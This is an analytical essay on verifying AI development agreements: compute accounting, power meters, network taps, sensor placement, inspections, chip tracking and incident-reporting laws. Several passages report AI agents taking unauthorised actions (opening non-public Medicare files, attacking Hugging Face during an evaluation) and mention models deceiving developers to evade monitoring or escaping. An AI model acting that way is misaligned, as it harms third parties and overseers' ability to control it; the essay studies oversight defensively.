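Power and chip readings can show that a declaration is wrong, but an inspector needs more detailed records to establish what the chips did. One such record is a workload log, in which the operator lists the jobs that each chip ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an inspector could use such logs to show that too little chip time remains for an undeclared run. For example, 100,000 chips provide 9 million chip-days in 90 days. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.9 million chip-days. If inspectors have confirmed log entries for 8.1 million chip-days, the remaining 0.9 million are too few for that run.

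The argument works only if the entries are true. Inspectors can check them by re-running a random sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. If a repeat run always exposes a false entry, sixty checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one when 5% of entries are false, but only a 45% chance when 1% are. Re-running needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak code or model parameters, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. But it could also help detect capability jumps. To repeat a segment from the middle of a training run, inspectors need the checkpoint at which it began, and with the developer's permission they could test that checkpoint's abilities.

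Network taps would give inspectors a record that doesn't come from the operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes taps that save random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip or server. Analysts would check whether the declared code could have produced those samples. The volume of traffic can also help show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart note that chips serving text to users need to send far less data to the outside than chips that share a training run with another site.

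*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that passes through. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. The taps are meant to make it infeasible to secretly send out the results of undeclared work, though they would not stop the work itself inside the cluster. The researchers have not built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

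Satellites can photograph a site without the operator's cooperation. The images can show a large building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a model. Scher and Thiergart warn that secret data centres may be hard to detect and that a training run can be spread over many sites, so they prefer to track the chips themselves.

| Method | What it measures | What one has to trust | Maturity |
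|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power meter | Rhythm and total energy of the site's load | The meter and its seals | Simulations only |
| Probe on a chip's power supply | Current that one chip draws | The probe and its seals | Laboratory tests on one H200 |
| Chip telemetry | Nine readings per chip | The operator, until hardware protects the readings | Counters in wide use, protections missing |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or leaving the site | Taps that both sides have inspected | Designs |
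| Workload logs | Jobs that the operator says it ran | The operator, until someone checks the entries | Logs are routine, independent checks are not |
| Partial re-running | Whether declared jobs give the declared results | The data centre that repeats them | Proposal |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling and power lines | The image supplier | In commercial use, but blind to computation |

A facility meter is a sensible first instrument because one device can cover a whole site and the operator doesn't have to reveal any code. If a developer has declared only inference at a site and the meter shows a pattern typical of training, the tracker could raise an alarm within the hour. Inspectors would then compare the alarm with the site's logs and known machinery, and ask for a checkpoint if they found no harmless explanation. If the test took ten days, nearly all of the delay would come from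 obtaining the model and testing it.

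## Which clusters to monitor, and how many

A power meter covers one site and an inspector can visit only one site at a time, so a network with limited money has to choose which sites to monitor. The coverage formula given earlier weights each site by w_i, its share of the jump probability, and does not include distance. Two clusters on the same street may each need an observer because they are training models for rival companies, and a region without a large cluster may need none.

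### Following the computation

Nobody can measure w_i directly. A site's share of frontier training compute is the most practical substitute, since more training means more chances for a jump.

Suppose a country has 200 AI data centers, and the largest five hold 60% of its frontier training compute, 12% each. Monitoring those five covers 60%. Monitoring five sites at random covers 2.5% on average, because each site has a 5-in-200 chance of selection. Of these random draws, 88% include none of the largest five and cover only about 1%.

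After the largest five sites, each additional site adds little coverage. If the other 195 are equal in size, each adds about 0.2 percentage points, so raising coverage from 60% to 80% takes 98 more sites.

Compute share is an imperfect guide to where a jump will occur, because a small team with a new method could also produce one. If a fifth of jumps were equally likely to occur at any site, regardless of size, monitoring the five largest sites would cover 48.5% of jumps instead of 60%. That is still 19 times the average coverage from monitoring five random sites.

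Real data centers are also very unequal in size. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) reports that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. This includes chips that serve users, so it is only indirect evidence of where training happens.

Monitoring a high share of chips can also leave a large number unmonitored. If the world had 10 million AI chips and 95% of them were at monitored sites, the other 500,000 would be enough for five training runs of 100,000 chips each.

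Testing the models takes fewer agreements than metering the sites. If two companies operate the five largest clusters, a network needs a power meter at each of the five sites but only two agreements to receive checkpoints for testing.

### Adding one site at a time

When every training run stays at one site, designers can choose the sites with the highest w_i. The choice is harder when observers overlap, as when a run uses two sites and an observer at either would see it.

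A common method is greedy placement. The designer picks the site that covers the most, then repeatedly picks the site that adds the most coverage to those already chosen, until the budget runs out. Choosing 20 of 200 sites this way takes 3,810 comparisons, whereas checking every possible set of 20 would take about 1.6 × 10^27.

The greedy method does not always find the best set of sites. Suppose there are two observers to place. One at site A would cover 40% of the jump probability, and one at B or C would cover 30%. B and C have no runs in common, but each shares runs with A that account for 20 percentage points. The greedy method picks A first and then gains only 10 points from B or C, for a total of 50%. Choosing B and C would cover 60%.

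There is a limit to how badly it can do. Let V be the best coverage that any k sites could achieve, and G the coverage so far. Adding all k of the best sites would close the gap, V − G, so at least one of them must close 1/k of it by itself. The greedy method picks a site at least as good as that one. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of V, which gives

greedy coverage ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · V

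The guarantee is 75% of the best value for two sites and 67% for five. As the number of sites grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

*Near-optimal Sensor Placement for Detecting Stochastic Target Trajectories in Barrier Coverage Systems* (Kim, Stilwell and colleagues, 2025) relies on this guarantee to place simulated seafloor sensors for detecting ships near Hampton Roads, Virginia. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The 63% guarantee applies to the simplified measure the paper uses for the chance of detecting every ship.

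The proof requires that adding a site never reduces coverage, that a site adds no more to a large network than to a small one, and that every site costs the same. An alarm rule that requires two observers to agree breaks the second condition. The first observer then adds nothing, so the greedy method cannot rank the sites when choosing the first one. When costs differ, designers need a modified version that also uses coverage per unit of cost.

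Even when the conditions hold, greedy placement is guaranteed to be near-optimal only under the designer's estimates of w_i. If those estimates are wrong, the network may be far from optimal for the jumps that actually occur.

### Wide coverage or busy places

*Simulations of Sparse Static Detector Networks for City-Scale Radiological/Nuclear Detection* (Rofors, Abgrall and colleagues, 2024) used greedy placement to position up to 200 radiation detectors in a simulation of downtown Chicago, with 9,000 vehicle routes through an area of 6 by 6 kilometres. The first detector went to the location with the most traffic, and about 12% of routes passed within 100 metres of it.

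When each later detector was placed, a route that already passed n detectors counted for σ^n points. With σ at 0.01, detecting the same vehicle a second time was worth almost nothing, so the detectors were spread out. With σ at 0.9, a second detection was worth 0.9 points and a third 0.81, so the detectors were concentrated at busy junctions.

| Layout of 200 detectors | Routes that pass at least one | Detectors passed on an average route |
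|---|---|---|
| Wide coverage (σ = 0.01) | 100% | about 5 |
| Busy places (σ = 0.9) | about 80% | about 25 |

The strength of the source determined which layout detected more. With 100 detectors, the wide layout found nearly all sources with a radioactivity of 100 microcuries. The busy layout found 76% when each detector worked alone and about 85% when the network pooled their data. Better analysis could not detect vehicles that never passed a detector.

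For very weak sources, the busy layout with pooling was better. It found up to 35% of 5-microcurie sources when the network combined readings along a vehicle's possible route, while detectors working alone found none in either layout. If three detectors each record a signal 1.5 times the noise, the combined signal is 1.5 × √3, or about 2.6, times the combined noise, just above the 2.5 that Rofors and colleagues required for an alarm from a single detector.

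Pooling works only if the network can identify which readings belong together. Adding everything that three detectors recorded during a journey would hide the signal in background radiation. Cameras that matched vehicles by color removed about half of the unrelated background. The best pooling results are somewhat optimistic, because the simulation sorted readings using the true source and background counts, which a real network would not have.

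This suggests covering each important cluster once before adding second observers, at least if the goal is to catch large capability jumps. Several observers of the same run become more useful when each sees only weak evidence. A slightly high test score, an unusual internal signal and an engineer's report might together justify a full test when none would alone, but the analysis has to link all three to the same checkpoint.

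The comparison is limited because a car that avoids one detector may pass another a few streets later, whereas a training run usually stays on one cluster. If that cluster is unmonitored, the network will usually have no other chance to detect a capability jump in that run.

Designers also have to decide whether they want to get early warning or find the source. In *Source Detection in Complex Networks*, a review of methods for tracing how things spread, Zhan, Ke and colleagues (2026) note that the best monitor positions for these two goals may differ. One electricity meter serving six campuses might reveal that a large run had started without showing which campus hosted it.

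### Permanent sensors and random inspections

Inspectors can cover more sites than permanent sensors can, but only for part of the time. Suppose there are 20 sites of equal size, and inspectors visit four each month, drawn at random. Each site has a 20% chance of a visit in any month, so the chance that a run lasting m months receives at least one visit is

1 − 0.8^m

| Length of run | Chance of at least one visit |
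|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% |
| 3 months | 49% |
| 6 months | 74% |
| 12 months | 93% |

Four permanent sensors would cover only 20% of the runs at these sites. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have to visit 11 of the 20 every month to catch 90% of three-month runs.

An inspector who visits before the jump can find the run but not the jump. If inspections take place at the end of each month and the jump is equally likely in any of the three months, an inspector arrives between the jump and the end of the run only 35% of the time. Permanent sensors avoid this problem at the sites they cover, so they are better for catching jumps if a jump has more than a 35% chance of happening at one of the four chosen sites. This is probably true of the largest sites.

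Random inspection leaves no site certain to escape attention. With fixed sensors, developers can move training to unmonitored sites, which changes the weights w_i. Even a developer with nothing to hide may do this to avoid paperwork, delays or the risk of leaks. If a quarter of the training at the five largest sites in the earlier example moved elsewhere, coverage would fall from 60% to 45% without any sensor failing. Rofors and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that vehicles of interest will follow ordinary traffic.

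A fixed rotation has the same weakness. Visiting each of the 20 sites once every five months, in a set order, would catch 60% of three-month runs if operators ignored the schedule, which is better than random selection. But operators who know the schedule can plan around it, which makes the 60% estimate unreliable.

This has come up in the debate over the Chip Security Act, an American bill against chip smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal background, and the bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method, so officials could still require surprise visits.

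Large clusters are hard to move quickly because they need power, cooling and fast connections between chips, so permanent sensors suit them best. Random inspections suit medium-sized sites, which are too numerous to monitor permanently and could more easily take on work from elsewhere.

### Size thresholds and chip registries

A size threshold determines which sites a rule covers. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which administers export controls, issued a rule to stop companies in restricted countries from getting around chip controls by renting computing power abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company based in China or certain other countries. This measure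 multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

The limit equals about 750 NVIDIA H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a cluster of this size performs about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than 1% of the 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier frontier run example. A monitoring network that used the same limit would include many sites that could not train a frontier model on their own.

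The rule also adds together the chips at linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that linked sites include those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Ten linked sites with 600 chips each would count as one site with 6,000. A monitoring rule needs a similar provision because linked sites can combine their chips to work on one model. The BIS rule triggers a license requirement and does not monitor training.

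To apply any threshold, officials have to know where the chips are. A registry lists each operator's chips and their locations, and officials can compare the total with the manufacturers' sales. If a manufacturer has shipped a million chips to a country and the country's registry lists 930,000, the missing 70,000 could form a frontier-scale cluster. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

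A registry is cheap and gives designers the data they need to estimate w_i, but its entries can become outdated between checks. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay in place. Scher and Thiergart say governments could use this method immediately if they had physical access.

### Checking a chip's location

A remote location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, because the 10 milliseconds cover the trip in both directions. Checks from several servers narrow down where the chip could be. Each chip signs its answer with a secret key, so the method depends on hardware that protects the key.

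There is disagreement about whether this is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said representatives of NVIDIA, which belongs to the association, had told him privately that the company could implement them. He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

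NVIDIA has since partly settled the question. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA will also keep checking in person that chips remain where customers are allowed to have them. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* points out that the company has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties.

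Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. According to NVIDIA, a small program on each server sends data on temperature, power, errors and use to a central service without changing the server's settings. Operators can view their chips by site. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also checks a signed record from each chip to confirm that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The service supports the older Hopper generation, but without this check. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published before the new requirement, reports that NVIDIA's tracking software estimates location partly from network delays, and that the company did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

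The service covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, about as many as a single large training run may use. The new requirement does not apply to American operators, so it does not cover a training run in the United States. It could still help find a large group of chips that had left their registered site.

Congress may soon require broader monitoring. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill. If passed, the act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. That would show which country a chip is in, but not what it is computing.

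### Adding up chip-hours across sites

Chip-hour accounting, which compares the work a cluster could have done with the work inspectors have confirmed, can help with that. The earlier example applied it to one large cluster, but with many sites, inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip-hours at all of them.

Suppose 40 sites have 10,000 chips each. Over 90 days, each site provides 900,000 chip-days, and inspectors confirm 90% of its log entries, leaving 90,000 chip-days unexplained. That is only 3% of the 2.9 million chip-days needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so each site passes when judged alone. But the 40 sites together have 3.6 million unexplained chip-days, more than enough for the run. To rule it out, inspectors would have to confirm about 92% of the entries at every site, assuming that chips at different sites could work together as efficiently as chips in one cluster.

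### When training spreads out or becomes cheaper

Chips at different sites do not yet work together easily, but developers are improving the methods for distributed training. If these methods become efficient enough, a developer could train a frontier model on many clusters that are each too small for a monitoring network to track. Better algorithms have a similar effect because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

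For a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the slower of those estimates implies that it would take about 3.4 years before a 750-chip cluster could train an equally capable model in 90 days. The faster estimate shortens that to 11 months.

An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, separates these difficulties. A hidden cluster is a detection problem, and a run spread across companies or countries is a problem of accounting and attribution. More efficient training is a third problem, which even perfect knowledge of every chip would not solve, because it changes how much capability developers can get from a given amount of computation.

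Barnett lists several responses to distributed training. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or monitor smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, and intelligence agencies could search for secret projects. Scher and Thiergart prefer limits on how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links with each other but only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the chips to contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

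If training comes to require less compute, the main responses are to lower the compute threshold repeatedly and to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Lower thresholds add more sites to monitor, and Barnett expects that compute-based governance would become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Research restrictions would be hard to verify, particularly once AI systems can do much of the research.

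These arguments apply most strongly to a ban on dangerous training, which is the case Barnett and the verification report address. Providing only early warning is easier. Cheaper training mostly lets smaller developers reach capabilities that larger ones already have, while capabilities new to the world will more often appear in the largest runs, which also benefit from better algorithms. Developers also have less reason to hide training that is legal. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to remain in a few large data centers if nobody restricts them, but expect attempts to hide them if an agreement restricts them.

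The exception is a small developer that discovers a much better method before the leading companies do. Choosing sites by compute share would give such a developer almost no weight.

### Three inspections or seven

No network covers everything, so someone has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious events. According to War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

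To calculate the effect of the difference, suppose that seismologists record 20 ambiguous events in a year, two of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose which events to inspect at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of inspecting at least one of the two tests |
|---|---|
| 3 | 28% |
| 7 | 59% |

In practice, inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious events first. But no calculation can show whether 28% is enough to deter a government from testing, or 59% enough to reassure its rival. The two numbers in the negotiations were political judgments, as War on the Rocks observes. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

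The Soviet government had reason to want fewer visits because inspectors could also spy. AI developers and governments face the same trade-off between verification and secrecy. To confirm that a run stayed below a compute limit, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and workload details. These could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work, and how a company organises its training. Even a series of summary reports could show the pace of a company's experiments. Better AI systems may also later extract more from stored data than anyone expected when the company handed it over.

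A War on the Rocks article proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and let the inspected party verify what inspectors collect, keep and disclose. The article concedes that whether this can work against a hostile government is still conjecture. A facility power meter comes closer to this separation than most instruments because it reveals no code, but inspectors can also learn less from it. Designers who want more certainty about a site will usually need access to more of its secrets, which will increase the operator's resistance.

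### A design for a fixed budget

Suppose the network has 120 units of money a year to divide among the same 200 sites. The largest five sites account for 60% of the probability of a jump, the next 35 for 30%, and the smallest 160 for 10%. Registering a site costs 0.05 units, an inspection costs 1, and a permanent observer (a power meter and regular access to checkpoints) costs 10.

| Group | Share of jump probability | Monitoring | Annual cost |
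|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 5 sites | 60% | Permanent observer | 50 |
| Next 35 sites | 30% | Five random inspections a month | 60 |
| Smallest 160 sites | 10% | Registration only | none beyond registration |
| All 200 sites | 100% | Registration and location checks | 10 |

A permanent observer at one of the largest sites adds 12 points of coverage, or 1.2 points per unit of money. An observer at a medium-sized site would add only 0.09 points per unit. Random inspections of the medium-sized sites add 0.19 points per unit, about twice as much. They have a 1 − (30/35)^3, or 37%, chance of reaching a three-month run, which adds 11 points of coverage in total.

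The design therefore covers 71% of three-month runs. This table compares it with other ways to spend the same money, and includes a case in which developers move a fifth of the training at the five largest sites to medium-sized sites without permanent observers.

| Plan | Runs covered | Runs covered if training moves |
|---|---|---|
| Observers at 5 sites, inspections at 35 | 71% | 64% |
| Observers at the largest 11 sites, no inspections | 65% | 53% |
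| Random inspections of the largest 40 sites | 49% | 49% |
| Random inspections of all 200 sites | 13% | 13% |

If the standard is that an observer must be present at some point between the jump and the end of the run, the advantage of inspections over 11 permanent observers shrinks to three percentage points (68% against 65%). The better reason to pay for inspections is that they limit the loss of coverage when developers move training to other sites. In the last two plans, no site has a permanent observer, so developers have no reason to move training to avoid one.

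Routine inspections of the smallest sites are hard to justify on these numbers. Reassigning one of the five monthly inspections to them would gain 0.2 points of coverage but lose 2 points. It makes more sense to inspect a small site when there is a reason to suspect it, such as an unexplained rise in power use, chips that fail a location check, or a tip from an employee.

Sites should also move between the groups as they change. A registered site that doubles its chips might join the inspection pool, and one that plans a run above a set number of FLOP might need a permanent observer before the run starts. The costs here are invented, and nobody has published real ones for such a network. If a permanent observer cost 4 units instead of 10, the network could afford observers at the 27 largest sites. They would cover 79% of runs, and the network could do without random inspections, as long as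 little training moved to the sites left out.

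## How a detection leaves the company

The first evidence of a capability jump usually appears inside the company, whether it comes from a test, an internal signal or an engineer. The people who could defend against the new capability learn of it only if several others pass the finding on.

### Four handoffs

Suppose an engineer sees a model in training break into a practice server that no earlier checkpoint had broken into. The engineer tells the safety staff, who tell the executives. An executive authorises a report to a government office, which forwards it to the defenders. If each of these four handoffs has a 0.9 probability of happening in time, the warning has only a 66% chance of reaching the defenders in time, compared with the 90% that the earlier example allowed for the whole reporting step.

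The engineer may mistake the break-in for a bug in the practice server and restart the server, which destroys the evidence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants developers to keep continuous records because the early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten. For a capability jump, the records to keep are the checkpoint, the prompts and the harness.

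Safety staff have good reason to rerun the test before they alarm anyone, but each rerun takes days. They can avoid most of this delay by sending their superiors a provisional notice and correcting it later.

Executives have the strongest reasons to wait. A report could postpone a launch, bring in regulators or show competitors what is possible. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that a company might fail to alert the authorities because it feared legal liability or leaks of trade secrets. If the legal deadline runs from the company's own conclusion, an executive can also delay it by ordering another assessment.

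An outside evaluator may need the company's permission to tell anyone else about a detection. The government office that is last to receive the report may have no duty to forward it.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

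The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

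New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and shorten the main reporting deadline to 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also makes delay harder by starting the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also uses a reasonable-belief standard.

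In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission has had the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Another law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, criticizes the code for leaving the criteria for a serious incident unclear.

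| Law | Main incident deadline | Recipient | What the recipient learns about unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | The same, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
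| EU AI Act and code | 2 or 5 days for the cases above | The EU's AI Office | A notice based mainly on compute, and a safety report before market release |

None of these laws requires a developer to report a sudden capability gain in an unreleased model when it happens. California's legislators evidently considered such gains, because they wrote in their findings that incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But all four kinds of incident involve harm or deception, and a model that has just learned to break into hospital networks may not have harmed or deceived anyone.

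The AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report a detection. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model having "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. The act presumes that a model has them above 10^25 FLOP. The earlier example run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP passes that level on day 3, so the notice would be due by day 17 at the latest. The Commission would learn from it that a large model exists, but a jump on day 60 would not require a second notice.

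ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code's main document, a Model Report on the model's characteristics, its risks and the developer's safeguards. The developer must submit this report before placing the model on the market, which could be months after the jump.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement before developing a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, New York's statement covers the company's identity, contacts and ownership.

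In the three states, an early official report is most likely to come through the summary of risks from internal use. In the hypothetical run, the developer finished its full assessment on day 25. If the next quarterly summary were equally likely to fall on any day after that, it would reach the state around day 70 on average, and by day 116 at the latest. The summary would include the new skill only if the developer counted it as a catastrophic risk from internal use, which it might not do for a checkpoint that nobody outside the training team had used.

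Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised in its framework to report any jump above a stated size within a week, it would be legally bound to do so. It would have little commercial reason to make that promise unless its competitors did the same.

### Delays in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give real figures for how long information takes to travel. Both involved AI agents taking unauthorised actions, so they are only indirect evidence about capability jumps.

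On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on when in August it found out, the company took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

More than half of the delay therefore came before any reporting deadline could have begun. Under a 72-hour rule, Australia would have heard between day 47 and day 77. That would have helped, but faster detection inside OpenAI could have saved more time.

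The other incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

In this case the victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer knew that it was responsible. A capability jump has no victim at first, so nobody outside the company could raise the alarm. The Medicare case is probably the better guide, because there too the developer had to discover the event for itself. But a company that tests its checkpoints every week is looking for jumps, so it may find one sooner than it would find an agent's stray action in a huge volume of logs.

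Neither incident is likely to meet California's definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Either incident could still qualify as deception, depending on what the agents did to OpenAI's own controls.

### Two federal bills

Unlike existing laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a developer to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a model had certain capabilities. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in June and described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. The capabilities include skills that could materially help an attacker against important software or critical infrastructure, or help someone obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The ability to speed up AI research substantially would also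 count if the model showed it unprompted.

The model need not have been released or have harmed anyone. Some near misses would count too, such as when a serious incident was avoided only because the user had no bad intentions.

In the hypothetical run, reruns confirmed the jump on day 11. The report would be due on day 18 if that was enough for a reasonable belief, or on day 32 if the company argued that it believed the result only after the full assessment. To discourage such waiting, the bill allows companies to file an incomplete first report and supplement it later.

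The bill would apply to models that reach a certain level of capability, regardless of how large or fast the gain was. If a model that was already dangerous enough to report jumped again, the developer might argue that a supplement covered the new jump. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the bill covers. In July the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

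The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, keeps the states' approach of reporting incidents, with a 72-hour deadline. But it drops the requirement that loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's parameters cause death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face would be much more likely to qualify under this definition, but a capability jump in a model that stayed under control still would not qualify.

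Neither bill can make a developer report something it has not noticed. A company that ran few tests during training would seldom have a reasonable belief that it had something to report, so a reporting duty could discourage testing unless the law also set a minimum testing schedule.

### Routes around the executives

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Since then METR has published its November assessment of Anthropic, which it had begun a month before the pledge, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside groups.

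An embedded evaluator could shorten the wait for a second opinion. In the hypothetical run, the outside experts could have started on day 6, when the automated tests began, instead of after the reruns on day 11. Whether the government hears any sooner depends on whom the evaluator may tell. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how much control a company can keep under a voluntary arrangement.

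The FRONTIER Act would let evaluators report directly to the government. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would send each assessment to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The organisation would also have to describe any important limits on its access, so officials would know what it had been unable to check. Assessments could be six months apart, but the bill also allows for supplemental reports.

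In the example with four handoffs, suppose an embedded evaluator has a 70% chance of warning the government directly after the safety staff learn of the jump. If this is independent of what the executives do, the chance that the warning reaches the defenders in time rises from 66% to 76%. The evaluator doesn't help if an engineer says nothing or an office fails to forward the report.

Auditors are too slow to give a warning. From 2028, Illinois' law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed its requirements on safety frameworks and disclosure. An auditor could still test whether the internal route works, for example by choosing five surprising test results from the past year and tracing how long each took to reach an executive.

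Employees can go to the authorities even when the company has no duty to report. California forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but an incident need not have occurred, so a capability jump could justify a protected disclosure.

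But covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains the model and notices the jump by accident may not be covered. Illinois uses the same definition in its AI law, but its general Whistleblower Act protects other employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to the public.

Large developers in both states must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. The company must give the employee monthly updates and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A company that did only the minimum could take three months to show its directors a warning about a jump.

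Governments may also need to warn one another. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if an agent escaped from one country and attacked systems in the other. It is less suited to capability jumps, because a government that reported one would be telling its rival what had become possible. A government could also report only those jumps that its own companies had already disclosed.

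### An office to receive warnings

Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote their early-warning proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. They wanted Congress to set up the coordinating office in BIS, the export-control agency, because an executive order already required developers to report some test results there. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the office would now need a new legal basis for requiring reports or have to rely on voluntary ones.

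Reports could come from company staff, government evaluators, contractors or independent researchers. The office would judge how urgent each one was and send it to a working group for that kind of risk. A lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons, would run each group, with companies and outside experts as members. The group would check the claim and plan a response. If hundreds or thousands of lives were at risk, the President and the National Security Council would take over.

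Under the proposal, 15 staff would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, at an estimated cost of $8 million a year. At the upper end, each person would handle about 67 reports a year, or one every four working days. That is enough time to read a report and find the right agency, but not to repeat a two-week assessment.

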